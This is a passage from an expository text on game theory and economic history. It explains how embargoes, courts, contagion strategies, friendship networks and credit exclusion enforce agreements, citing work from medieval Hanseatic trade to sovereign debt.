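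After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, a group of German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reports a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Because Bremen refused to join the embargo, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor, the German trading posts in foreign ports. Any town that undercut an embargo now risked the same exclusion.

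The Germans left Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other foreigners. Bruges gave way and kept to the charters it agreed with them, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. A new dispute arose around 1350, when Bruges would not compensate the Germans for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. The German towns had formed a league, the Hansa, and its first general assembly took control of the Kontor in 1356. The Hansa declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened any town or merchant who broke it with permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to weaken the embargo by offering privileges to Kampen, which was outside the league, and to Cologne, which was inside it. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

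This history supports Greif's account fairly well. The same city faced merchants from the same towns each time, and it treated them better once they could discipline one another. But this is only one city, and other things, such as the size of the German trade, may also have changed over the eighty years. Each embargo also shows that the threat of one had failed to deter, whereas in the model's equilibrium the ruler never cheats. Greif treats the conflicts as periods when the merchants' organisation had not yet adapted to its circumstances.

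An embargo could also get a ruler to make a promise without making that promise reliable. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz sent ambassadors to Genoa, offered to repay the traders' losses and pledged to treat them well. The Genoese lifted their embargo and returned in large numbers, but robbers took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of them. A later ruler invited them to return but could not offer the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away.

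### Were the guilds protecting trade or restricting it?

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject much of this account. Most merchant guilds were local bodies with privileges from their own rulers, and only a minority traded abroad. Guilds often made trade less safe by fighting one another over privileges. A big port usually had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, so a ruler who cheated one could still rely on the others for trade. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When the Venetians boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, other merchants kept goods moving through those ports.

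Dessí and Ogilvie also give a different account of the 1358 embargo. In their account, smugglers from inside and outside the Hansa weakened it, and the Flemish rulers afterwards rewarded the chief embargo-breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with extensive privileges. Such rewards give others a reason to break future embargoes. Dessí and Ogilvie concede that a partial embargo by a large enough group could still do harm, and that Flanders suffered economically during this one.

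Some merchants' home cities could also retaliate by force. In 1231 the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods, and Genoa's fleet attacked him. Good treatment of Genoese or Venetian traders is therefore weaker evidence that boycotts deterred rulers than good treatment of merchants with no navy.

In Dessí and Ogilvie's own model, rulers support guilds because guilds make trade easier to tax. The ruler cannot see how good a year's trade has been. A tax collector can, but he may falsely report a bad year and keep the difference, and he is too poor to pay in advance for the right to collect the tax. Merchants who pool their capital can afford to pay the ruler a lump sum before trading. They also pay a fixed sum afterwards, and he gives them a monopoly in return. The ruler and the guild gain, while consumers and excluded traders lose.

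Greif asked why powerful rulers would welcome foreign guilds if these were only cartels bargaining against them. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that the guilds paid them to. Greif also points to growth in trade, which a simple cartel would have restricted. Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled, from under 500 lire a year to 1,057, after a security agreement in 1161 that cut customs fees only slightly. The increase is good evidence that merchants cared about safety, but not much evidence about embargoes, because Greif attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the local ruler.

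Greif accepts that the Hansa went on to crush competing merchants once its own members were safe. A guild that can discipline a ruler can also sell him its cooperation, which leaves merchants outside the guild with no protection from either the guild or the ruler.

### Whether guilds had to police their members

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, accept that guilds could deter rulers but argue that they did not need to coerce their members. In their account, an embargo ends as soon as the ruler compensates the victims. The Genoese embargo of Tabriz ended after a promise of compensation. In 1407 the threat of a Hanseatic embargo pushed the English government into negotiating compensation for merchants whom English pirates had robbed.

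When the ruler can end an embargo by paying compensation, he would rather settle with the guild and regain all his trade than keep trading with only a few merchants. He therefore gains by taxing the embargo-breakers without protecting them, and then settling. In the earlier example, suppose that the 25 victims demand 2.2 in compensation in the next round, which exactly cancels the ruler's gain from cheating them. Cheating 71 embargo-breakers and then settling is worth about 25 to the ruler in present value, compared with about 18 from dealing honestly with them indefinitely. Merchants foresee this and stay away. The embargo therefore deters cheating under the same condition as before, c ≤ (τ − c) × d/(1−d), without any fines or expulsions.

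The guild has to limit its membership. If it declared an embargo on behalf of any merchant, newcomers would keep arriving past x* until nobody made a profit. It therefore protects only its members, and the ruler can treat outsiders as he likes. Von der Fehr and Harbord add that the members would prefer a guild smaller than x*, because each would then make more profit. On this point they partly agree with Dessí and Ogilvie.

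The argument shows that an embargo could hold without coercion, but it is less convincing as history. The Hansa posted ships to stop smugglers and threatened permanent exclusion, and the penalty for breaking an embargo on Novgorod was death. These precautions would be hard to explain if merchants had stayed away in their own interest. The argument also has a theoretical weakness, because embargo-breakers might form a rival guild and offer the ruler the same terms. Von der Fehr and Harbord find that the first guild is then safe only if it has exactly x* members.

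They also question whether the original model needs a guild. It assumes that a ruler who neglects one merchant in 100 saves a hundredth of his spending on protection. But if that merchant leaves a port at its peak, the spending hardly falls. If neglecting a merchant saves the ruler only what he would have saved had the merchant stayed away, a boycott by the victim alone deters as well as an embargo by everyone. The original result still holds if the ruler gains by seizing goods, as in Tabriz, so the case for a guild is strongest where the danger was confiscation.

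### Wronging one group with another's support

Bruges relied on a division when it cheated the Germans but kept its agreements with the Italians and Spaniards, and rulers can exploit the same kind of division at home. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups and can survive the opposition of either, but not both. If he violates the rights of one group, the other has to decide whether to join in resisting him. Resistance is costly, and it fails unless both groups take part.

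The ruler can discourage other groups from joining the victim's resistance by sharing what he takes. Suppose he seizes 3 from group A and gives 1 of it to group B, and each group loses 1 by resisting. If B joined A, it would lose 2 in that round and gain nothing. B has reason to join only if it expects A to do the same when the ruler targets B, and A has to believe that B expects this. If each group thinks the other won't resist, neither will, and the ruler can keep exploiting A indefinitely.

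The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. They may differ in wealth, religion or region, and what one group considers an unlawful seizure, the other may consider an overdue tax. A ruler can then take a little more each time without doing anything both regard as a breach. A constitution or a pact between political leaders can remove this ambiguity by providing a *focal point*, a rule that parties converge on because each expects the others to. The merchants of the Hansa seem to have learned something similar, since the privileges Bruges granted them in 1360 went into great detail to rule out one-sided interpretations.

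Weingast applies the argument to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II acted against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading men of both parties abandoned him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that both parties now called illegal. A later king who repeated one of them would have found it harder to convince either party that only the other was affected.

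A law can help people coordinate resistance to a ruler even when no court can enforce it against him. Dragu and Polborn (2013) make this argument in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* about the administrators rulers depend on to carry out abuses. An official who would be afraid to refuse an order alone may refuse it if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. The law can create that expectation if everyone knows which orders break human rights law and knows that everyone else knows. Publicising the law may therefore affect how a government behaves.

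### Cheating one supporter and losing them all

Even a ruler who can do without some of his subjects needs the people who keep him in power. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who recruits captains to fight for him by promising each an income after victory. Once he has won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted to withhold their pay. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

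A leader's promise to his captains is only as credible as the reaction he would face for breaking it. An *absolute* leader, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain withdraws, but the others don't notice and go on fighting for a leader who is now weaker than they think. A court brings the captains together, so they hear each other's complaints and can infer from an unexpected absence that something is wrong. A leader with a court who cheats one captain may therefore lose the trust of all of them.

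How much this frightens the leader depends on how soon it hurts him. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains refuse to fight when the next challenger arrives, but the leader stays in power until then. In a strong court, the loss of confidence triggers an immediate challenge, and he falls.

In Myerson's numerical example, the leader's revenue is 90 per period, a challenger arrives every five periods on average, and the leader discounts the future at 5 per cent per period. In equilibrium each side has 30 captains. The leader must pay each captain 2.5 per period, or 75 in all. The 15 he keeps has a present value of 100, allowing for the chance of defeat. If he has a weak court and stops paying, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 360. The weak court therefore does not deter him, even though his eventual fall is certain. He pays if he has a strong court,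 because he would get nothing if he stopped.

Myerson concludes that a leader gains by creating a body that can bring him down. In his example, an absolute leader cannot credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court cannot do so against rivals with more than about 16. Greif makes a similar point about rulers who let foreign merchants organise, hold their own courts and elect consuls. These rulers helped the weaker merchants gain a threat against them because their promises attracted less trade without it.

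Captains also have a better reason than merchants to join in the punishment. A merchant who keeps trading during an embargo can get favourable terms because the ruler needs him more, so an embargo gets harder to hold as more merchants join it. Desertion gets easier as more captains leave, because a captain who stays after the others have gone will probably lose the battle. In the example, a force of about six or fewer is not worth joining even if the leader offers it his entire revenue.

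The captains still have to interpret the act the same way. Myerson describes their loss of trust as a move between equilibria, and he expects the court's culture to determine whether it happens. If the leader can persuade the court that the unpaid captain was a traitor, the others may see no broken promise and keep serving him.

The court does not protect people outside it. Myerson's leader has an agreement only with his active supporters, and he can pay every captain on time out of what he takes from everyone else. The court also does not restrain a leader who could defeat his challengers without captains, since he would not need to recruit any.

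## Breakdown that spreads from partner to partner

In Myerson's model, captains learn at court that a promise has been broken, and the German merchants relied on the Hansa to declare an embargo. A cascade can also spread without an organiser, and even without news of the breach. Kandori describes a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to him personally.

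The members pair off at random each round and play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nobody can recognise a partner or see what happens in other pairs, so a victim can't single out the person who cheated him or warn anyone about him. He can only change how he treats everybody. Under a *contagion strategy*, a player cooperates until somebody defects against him, then defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same to theirs, and at first the number of defectors roughly doubles each round. Eventually everyone defects, including the partners of the player who started it.

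### What the first defector loses

Suppose two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 plus an extra gain. The discount factor is 0.9. If the same two players met every round, the victim would react at once, and this would deter defection for any extra gain up to 9.

In a community of four strangers, the first defector has a two-in-three chance of meeting someone in the next round who still cooperates, and he can cheat that player too. The threat of contagion deters cheating there only for gains up to about 4.4. Among 100 players, the breakdown takes about eight rounds to reach nearly everyone, and the threat deters cheating only for gains up to about 1.1. Agreement B from the running example, where cheating gains 4, would hold among four strangers but not among 100.

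Still, deterrence weakens slowly as the community grows. Because the number of defectors doubles each round, a community a hundred times larger gives the first defector only about seven more rounds. Patience can make up for this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 100 players could deter a gain of about 15. *Lecture 16*, a set of course notes by Pei (2023), explains that the prospect of contagion deters the first breach for any gain and any number of players, as long as the players are patient enough and victims pass the breach on.

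### Why a victim might hold back

A victim may not want to spread the breakdown by cheating her next partner. Suppose that cheating gains only 0.2, and that one of the four players has just been cheated. In the next round she meets a player who has not yet seen a defection, while the first defector cheats the fourth player. If she cheats her partner, she gets 1.2 now and nothing afterwards, because nobody is left who cooperates. If she cooperates, she gets 1 now and her partner remains a cooperator. She then has a one-in-three chance of meeting him in the next round and cheating him then, which is worth 0.36 to her today and brings her total to 1.36, more than she would get by cheating him now.

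She can't tell whom she has met. There was a one-in-three chance that her partner would be the first defector, and cooperating with him would have left her with a loss. Kandori's solution relies on this loss being large enough that victims won't risk cooperating. In the example, a loss of 0.32 is enough. But Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. In a big community, a victim who has just seen the first breach will almost certainly meet a cooperator next, and she has a lot of future cooperation to protect.

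Small temptations are thus easy to deter if the breakdown spreads, but they also give a victim little reason to spread it by cheating her next partner. At a gain of 4, however, she would readily do so.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. Suppose everyone sees a coin toss after each round, and heads means an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. In the example, the first defector still gains 0.2 but now expects to lose about 0.39, so he is deterred. A victim who cheats her next partner also gains 0.2, but she expects to lose only 0.18 by doing so, because there may soon be an amnesty whatever she does. She therefore cheats, which makes the threat credible.

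The method works because one more defector matters less when there are already others. If a player turns her partner into a defector, that harms her later only if she meets him, or someone he has turned, before other defectors would have turned that person anyway. The chance of an amnesty can therefore be set so that players don't gain by starting a breakdown but do gain by continuing one. Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players can do this whatever the gain, the loss and the size of the community. They can even do it without the coin, for example by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and keeping a breach in one game from affecting the rest. The long gaps between a game's rounds make its future count for less, as the amnesty did.

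Both solutions assume that a victim gains immediately by cheating the next person, which is often false. A buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to deal with the next seller, who is probably honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) address this with a long opening phase in which cheated buyers carry on as normal. By the time the strategy lets them react, they expect the breakdown to have spread so far that their own restraint would preserve little cooperation. The construction is ingenious, but it demands a lot of foresight from people who know only their own dealings.

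### Breakdowns that start by mistake

In Kandori's original version, one defection destroys cooperation for everyone, even if it was accidental. The risk that a false alarm will end linked relationships also grows with the number of relationships. Suppose there are ten, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm per round. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If any alarm ends all ten relationships, they will last five or six rounds on average, compared with 50 for a separate relationship.

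False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party loses less by destroying relationships that were unlikely to last. Suppose each of the ten relationships is a copy of Agreement B, so that a party gains 4 per copy by breaching. If the copies are separate, the expected loss from a breach is about 7.5, so the party keeps them. Linking the copies lowers the expected loss to about 2.8 per copy, so the party does better to break them all at once.

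Ellison's amnesties help with accidental defections, since the community returns to cooperation after each amnesty. His equilibrium survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient, but it is less robust to players who always defect. Pei explains that a player who keeps meeting defectors may come to believe that the community is full of them, so an amnesty gives her no reason to cooperate again. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that even a small share of players committed to fixed behaviour destabilises the earlier mechanisms, although they propose a different combination of strategies that withstands them.

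*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) examines how much cooperation is possible when accidents are common. In its model, a deal always fails if either partner defects, but it sometimes fails even when both cooperate. Players change partners every round and can see each new partner's record of successes and failures. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a permanent defector with some probability, which the community sets just high enough to deter cheating. Other players defect against permanent defectors. Those deals fail too, so a cooperator matched with a defector can become one herself without ever having had an accident.

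Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare this community with fixed pairs who forgive failures in the same probabilistic way. When one honest deal in ten fails, their formulas give the following average payoffs for sufficiently patient players, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation:

| Gain from defecting | Community | Fixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
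| 0.6 | 0 | 0.93 |

When the temptation is small, the community does almost as well as the fixed pair. As the temptation grows, each failure has to bring a heavier punishment, and in the community that punishment spreads to people who had no part in the failure. Cooperation in the community becomes impossible once the temptation reaches a gain of about 0.52, a level that hardly affects fixed pairs.

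Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement has a comparative advantage in low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice or recommending people for jobs. Their conclusion depends on the temptation to defect growing faster than the value of the relationship as the stakes rise. Economists often assume that it does, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence. They also assume that two partners never both defect when cooperating would be stable and better for both. Without that restriction, a community can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair.

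If they are right, parties to a high-stakes agreement would do better to rely on a lasting direct relationship and good ways of telling a breach from an accident than to rely mainly on the threat of a general loss of trust. It also helps if people can refuse to deal with someone who has a bad record. A refused deal doesn't count as a failure, so it doesn't damage the refuser's own record, and the contagion stops. At a gain of 0.6, the option to refuse raises the community's average payoff from zero to about 0.87.

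### Keeping the damage local

A community can also limit contagion through its pattern of friendships. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan, 2012) models friends who occasionally need favours from each other. A friend can do the favour, at some loss to themselves, or refuse and lose the friendship for good. Everyone can see who is still friends with whom.

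Suppose doing a favour lowers a person's welfare by 4, and a friendship is worth 3 in expected future favours. Two people with no other friends will not help each other, because each would lose more by helping than by ending the friendship. Now suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are all friends. If Ann refuses Bob, she loses his friendship and has only Carol's left. That friendship is worth too little on its own for either to help the other, so it will end as soon as one of them needs help. Refusing Bob would therefore save Ann 4 but lose her 6, so she helps him.

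Carol's friendship with both Ann and Bob supports the link between them. The friendship between Ann and Carol fails because it depended on the other two friendships, so Carol doesn't have to decide to punish Ann or even be angry with her. This makes the threat more credible than one that requires Carol to give up something she would rather keep.

A larger ring of friends is similar but much more dangerous. If 20 people stand in a ring, each with two friends, one refusal leaves two people with a single friend each. Those friendships fail next, and the breakdown spreads round the ring until nobody has any friends left. Jackson and his co-authors show that a *social quilt* avoids this. In the simplest case, a quilt consists of triangles joined at their corners, with no larger loops. Someone who belongs to two triangles and refuses a favour in one of them loses two friends but keeps the other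 two, because the friendships in each triangle can last without the other triangle. The damage reaches only that person and their neighbours.

They then looked at who exchanged favours in 75 villages in rural India, and found that a high proportion of the pairs who did so had a friend in common. The theory predicts this, but people also tend to meet their friends through other friends, so the pattern could have arisen without any threat.

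Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks*, tested the theory more directly. They placed participants in small networks and repeatedly had a computer choose one of them to do a favour or delete a link. Participants deleted fewer links in networks where the theory predicts cooperation than in other networks. Social quilts did no better than the rest of these stable networks. The networks that did best were those in which a single deletion would make the whole network collapse.

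Gallo and colleagues think that such total collapses deter better because they are easier to foresee. To predict a partial collapse, a participant has to work out where it will stop. The shape of the network significantly affected behaviour only after participants had practised against computer players. Deterrence and safety conflict here, because the networks that best discouraged refusals were the ones in which an accidental refusal would do the most damage.

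### Experiments with strangers

Experiments on fixed pairs confirm that people cooperate more when they may deal with each other again. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* reports a cooperation rate of 9 per cent in one-shot games and 38 per cent in games with a three-in-four chance of another round. Results for strangers are less consistent.

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, put participants in groups of 6 or 14. Two players who cooperated earned 20 points each, and two who defected earned 10 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, there was a 90 per cent chance of another. In theory, contagion could have sustained full cooperation in these groups, but participants who changed partners every round soon settled into defecting. Neither smaller groups nor information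 about a partner's past made much difference. Some players tried unsuccessfully to coax the others back to cooperation.

Participants with a fixed partner learned to cooperate as they gained experience. When Duffy and Ochs moved a cooperating group from fixed partners to changing ones, cooperation broke down immediately. When they moved a group from changing partners to fixed ones, cooperation replaced defection just as easily.

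Camera and Casari (2009) got a more encouraging result in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, using groups of four and a 95 per cent chance of another round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points and mutual defection 10. Defecting against a cooperator earned 30 and left the cooperator with 5. Cooperation was high and rose with experience, even though participants saw only what happened in their own pairs.

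The different payoffs probably explain some of the contrast. If a breakdown spread instantly and ended cooperation permanently, Camera and Casari's participants would lose 57 times what they gained from one defection, while Duffy and Ochs's would lose only 9 times their gain. Camera and Casari also used smaller groups, although group size made little difference in Duffy and Ochs's experiment.

A high rate of cooperation doesn't show that participants feared contagion. Camera and Casari varied what participants could see to learn how they punished defectors. Cooperation was high when participants could see each person's identity and history, but not when they could see only the group's overall behaviour. It also rose when a player could give up 5 points to take 10 away from the current partner. On average, participants defected against people who had cheated them personally rather than punishing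 indiscriminately.

They also tended to ignore what a partner had done to others. Third parties may therefore know about a breach and still not react to it, which is a problem for any theory that relies on them, including Hobbes's reply to the Foole.

*Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers* studied individual players in similar groups of four. The average behaviour looked like grim trigger, but only about one participant in four acted consistently with it. Some people defected all the time, others kept cooperating, and these habits persisted. A breakdown spreading through such a group may therefore stop at a forgiving player, which helps innocent players but also makes it safer to defect first.

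### One strong player among many

The players in Kandori's community are all alike and cannot tell one another apart. A dominant state or company is easy to recognise, so its victims can direct their reaction at it instead of cheating others. Kandori's second result fits this case better. It shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that others update after each dealing. This spares the innocent, but it works only if people act on the label, and many of Camera and Casari's participants did not.

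The pattern of relationships also affects deterrence. In *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Ali and Miller (2013) study partners who know each other but see only their own dealings. If Ann cheats Bob, she may still have time to cheat Carol before the breakdown spreads from Bob to Carol. Deterrence depends on whether the breakdown reaches Carol before Ann can cheat her. Ali and Miller show that, for a given maximum number of partners per person, the most cooperative arrangement is a set of separate groups in which everyone deals with everyone else, because the breakdown then has the shortest distance to travel.

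A dominant party may instead have many partners who have no dealings with one another. If it cheats one of them, the victim can pass the breach on only to the dominant party, so each partner can rely only on its own direct retaliation. The dominant party may therefore have good reason to keep its partners apart. The partners can strengthen deterrence by dealing with each other, even if those dealings are otherwise worth little.

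Having many connected partners does not by itself protect a dominant party from the consequences of cheating. It can cheat several partners before any of them reacts, but the breakdown then starts in several places and comes back to it sooner. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Alexander Wolitzky in which players with more central positions in a network cooperate more, at least in the equilibrium with the most cooperation overall.

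The threat weakens more when a player can earn something alone. In the community of four, a player who could gain 4 by cheating kept the agreement because the breakdown would eventually leave him with nothing. Cooperation was worth 10 to him and defection about 9.3. Suppose one player could secure 0.2 per round alone whenever his partners refused to cooperate. Defection would then be worth about 10.9 to him, so he would start the breakdown. Once it was complete, he would lose four-fifths of his income per round and the other three would lose all of theirs.

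## Default on sovereign debt: lost credit and damage at home

A government that borrows abroad is like the player who could earn something alone, because it still has its own economy if lenders stop lending. It is also hard to sue, as *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains. The borrower's own courts may refuse the case, and the lender's courts often refuse it too, on the ground that states are equal and independent. A lender who wins still has to find assets to seize. Some creditors' governments used force in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s the United States had rejected it as a way to collect private debts. Governments have nevertheless kept borrowing abroad, and they usually repay.

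### Exclusion from future credit

Eaton and Gersovitz argue that a government repays because it expects to need another loan. A country whose harvests vary can borrow after a bad one and repay after a good one, so that its people eat roughly the same amount every year. If it defaults and lenders shut it out, the amount they eat rises and falls with the harvest.

Suppose a state's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad years. It borrows 20 in each bad year at 5 per cent interest and repays 21 in the next good year, so it can spend 100 in bad years and 99 in good years. If it keeps the 21 and nobody lends to it again, its spending permanently swings between 120 and 80. The harm depends on how much more a unit of spending matters in a bad year than in a good one. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of spending, a common assumption, and the state discounts the future at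 the same 5 per cent. The state is then better off repaying any loan of up to about 30. If its income swung only between 110 and 90, that limit would be about 10.

This limit is the state's *credit ceiling*. Lenders who know the ceiling will not lend above it, so in this simple case the state never defaults, although it may want to borrow more than it can. A higher interest rate doesn't make lending above the ceiling worthwhile, because a state that intends to default won't pay the interest either. When income is unpredictable, larger swings make losing access to credit more harmful, which discourages default, but they also bring more of the very bad years in which a state is most tempted to default.

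The threat of losing access to credit deters a state from defaulting only if it expects to borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a fast-growing country may never need another loan, so it may be a worse risk than a stagnant country with erratic harvests.

They also recognise that a defaulter could smooth its spending in other ways, such as building dams or holding reserves. But they expect creditors to seize whatever it keeps abroad, as American banks did with Iranian deposits in 1979, which may leave gold as the best reserve it can hold. The debate then turned to whether this is true.

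### Saving after a default

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) assume in *Sovereign Debt* that a defaulter can still save and buy insurance abroad at market rates. In the example, the state owes 21 in a good year. It defaults and deposits 19.05 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent. In the following bad year it withdraws 20, the same amount its lenders would have given it, and in the next good year it makes a new deposit.

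| What the state does | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 99 | 100 |
| Defaults and cannot save | 120 | 80 |
| Defaults and stores gold | 100 | 100 |
| Defaults and saves abroad at 5 per cent | 100.95 | 100 |

The state is better off after the default in every good year and no worse off in any bad one, however patient it is. Even gold, which earns no interest, would be enough here.

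A deposit is less useful when bad years come unpredictably, because several in a row could exhaust it, so the state then needs insurance. Suppose one harvest in four fails at random, and foreign lenders have agreed to give the state 30 after each failure in return for 10 after each good harvest. After a good harvest, the state can refuse to pay the 10 and instead buy a policy that pays 40 if the next harvest fails. At 5 per cent interest, a fair price for this policy is 9.52. If the state buys a new policy every year, it pays 9.52 instead of 10 after a good harvest. After a failure, it receives 40 and spends 9.52 on the next policy, which leaves it with 30.48 instead of 30. The insurer does not need to trust the state, because the state pays in advance.

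The same argument applies to any plan of loans and repayments that relies only on the threat of exclusion. The debt cannot outgrow the income that has to repay it, so at some point it reaches its highest level relative to the value of the country's future income. The state can then default and put the money it would have paid its lenders into a foreign account, drawing on the account whenever the plan would have given it a new loan. The account never runs out, because the debt under the plan would never have risen above that peak, and there is money left over.

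Lenders foresee that the state would do better to default when its debt peaks, so they refuse to let the debt get that high. But under any lower limit the debt would still have a peak, and the state would again do better to default there. The argument therefore rules out any debt at all.

In terms of the deterrence condition, a good enough savings account raises the outside option until the lending relationship is worth nothing to the borrower. Bulow and Rogoff's result depends on several assumptions:

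- Creditors cannot seize the defaulter's foreign savings.
- The state can buy insurance against the same misfortunes that its loans covered.
- Foreign banks and insurers keep their promises, even to a defaulter.
- The country's future income has a finite value at market interest rates. If the economy always grew faster than the interest rate, the state could repay old loans with new ones forever.
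- The default causes no other loss.

Bulow and Rogoff conclude that only direct sanctions can support lending to small countries. Their companion article, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, focuses on sanctions that obstruct a defaulter's trade and financial transactions. They largely dismiss collateral because most developing countries hold few seizable assets abroad relative to their debts.

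### How lenders have treated defaulters

Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) looks for evidence of lost credit and of sanctions in three centuries of lending, beginning with eighteenth-century Amsterdam. Tomz found that investors charged new borrowers higher interest than those with a record of paying, lowered the rate as new borrowers kept paying, and refused to lend to defaulters until they had settled with their creditors. In his account, investors refuse because they expect another default, not because they want to punish the last one. The refusal is therefore credible, and lenders do not have to organise it as the guilds organised their embargoes.

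Investors could learn a lot about borrowers in the 1930s. At the end of 1935, borrowers were failing to pay interest on 77 per cent of the outstanding Latin American dollar loans held by Americans, according to figures that Eaton and Gersovitz reproduce. The share was 100 per cent in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru but only 24 per cent in Argentina, whose national government kept paying. Tomz finds that investors thought better of Argentina for this. He also doubts that it paid out of fear for its trade. Britain bought much of Argentina's beef and could easily have retaliated, but Argentina also paid bondholders in the United States, which had far less leverage.

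This is fair evidence that lenders remember how governments treated their debts, but weaker evidence that this deters default. Private lending to the governments of poorer countries largely stopped from the 1930s to the 1970s, so those that kept a good record in the Depression gained little new credit from it for a long time. And a state that can save in the way Bulow and Rogoff assume has no reason to care what lenders remember.

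Philip II of Spain relied on bankers, most of them Genoese, to advance money between the arrivals of the silver fleets and to deliver it to his army in Flanders. He stopped payments to his bankers four times, in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, and borrowed again after each default. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed more than 400 of his loan contracts for *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2011). After the default of 1575, the Genoese cut him off. His unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and he came to terms with the bankers a year later.

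Drelichman and Voth explain why rival bankers did not take over lending to the king. The Genoese lent in overlapping groups, which held them together during the stoppage. An outsider who lent to the king would also have taken a serious risk, because the Genoese could offer the king good terms to default on the outsider. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright had described this threat in theory as "cheating the cheater". The threat undermines Bulow and Rogoff's assumption that a defaulter can always find a foreign bank that keeps its promises. If bankers cannot commit to keeping their promises either, a king who has cheated one group may have nowhere safe to put his money.

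Still, Philip defaulted four times. The bankers' stoppage, like the embargoes of Bruges, forced a settlement, but the prospect of it had not deterred him from defaulting.

### Distrust that spreads to other relationships

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, accept that a defaulter can save abroad, but they doubt that sanctions explain repayment, because there is little evidence that creditors imposed large ones in the twentieth century. They propose instead that default damages trust in relationships unrelated to debt. A foreign company that drills an oil well trusts the government not to confiscate the oil, and someone who opens a tortilla shop trusts it not to raise taxes once the shop is running. If default makes such people stop investing, the government loses investment that its savings abroad cannot replace.

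Suppose investors will fund a project that yields 15 per round as long as they keep 12, so the government gets 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the project would gain the government 12 now and lose it 27 later, so it is better off by 15 if it doesn't seize the project. Suppose the government also owes 11.1 on a foreign loan, and losing access to credit would cost it nothing. It would default if the loan were its only agreement. But if default also drives the investors away, the government will break both agreements or neither. Breaking both would gain it 23.1 and cost it 27, so it repays the loan.

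The calculation is the same as for two linked agreements, except that no clause or treaty connects these relationships. The other relationship must still have a surplus to contribute. A second foreign loan has none, so it would not help, even if defaulting on one loan ruined the government's standing with both groups of lenders. The investors can contribute a surplus because they bring in a benefit every round.

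Deterrence also depends on the government's patience. Cole and Kehoe's model has a known last round, and the government would do best to cheat everyone near the end. In the example, the investors' trust is worth more to the government than the debt only if at least 13 rounds remain before that final stretch.

Bulow and Rogoff briefly considered whether default might set off a trade war. Cole and Kehoe reply that nothing in such a model explains why trading partners would connect tariffs with debt, and that partners could just as well treat the two separately. In Cole and Kehoe's own model, observers connect the two because they learn something about the government from its default.

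For that to happen, observers must think there is some chance that the government is *honest*, meaning that it would hate to break any contract. An ordinary government then has reason to imitate an honest one. If it breaks a contract with its bankers, the investors learn that it is not honest and will cheat them too when it would gain from doing so, and they withdraw before it can. The chance can be tiny as long as the government expects enough future rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin used the same kind of uncertainty to stop cooperation unravelling when the end date is known.

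Observers could reasonably think instead that some governments always protect investors but care nothing for foreign bankers. A default would then leave investors' trust intact, because they would expect it from such a government. Cole and Kehoe maintain that their result holds whatever other types people consider possible, provided that one type hates breaking both contracts. That seems too strong, because a defaulter could pass for the type that is loyal only to investors. Observers may also blame a default on a failed harvest or a war, in which case they learn little about how the government would behave when it could afford to pay. So distrust spreads most readily after a breach that the government could have avoided, and among people who think faithlessness is a general trait.

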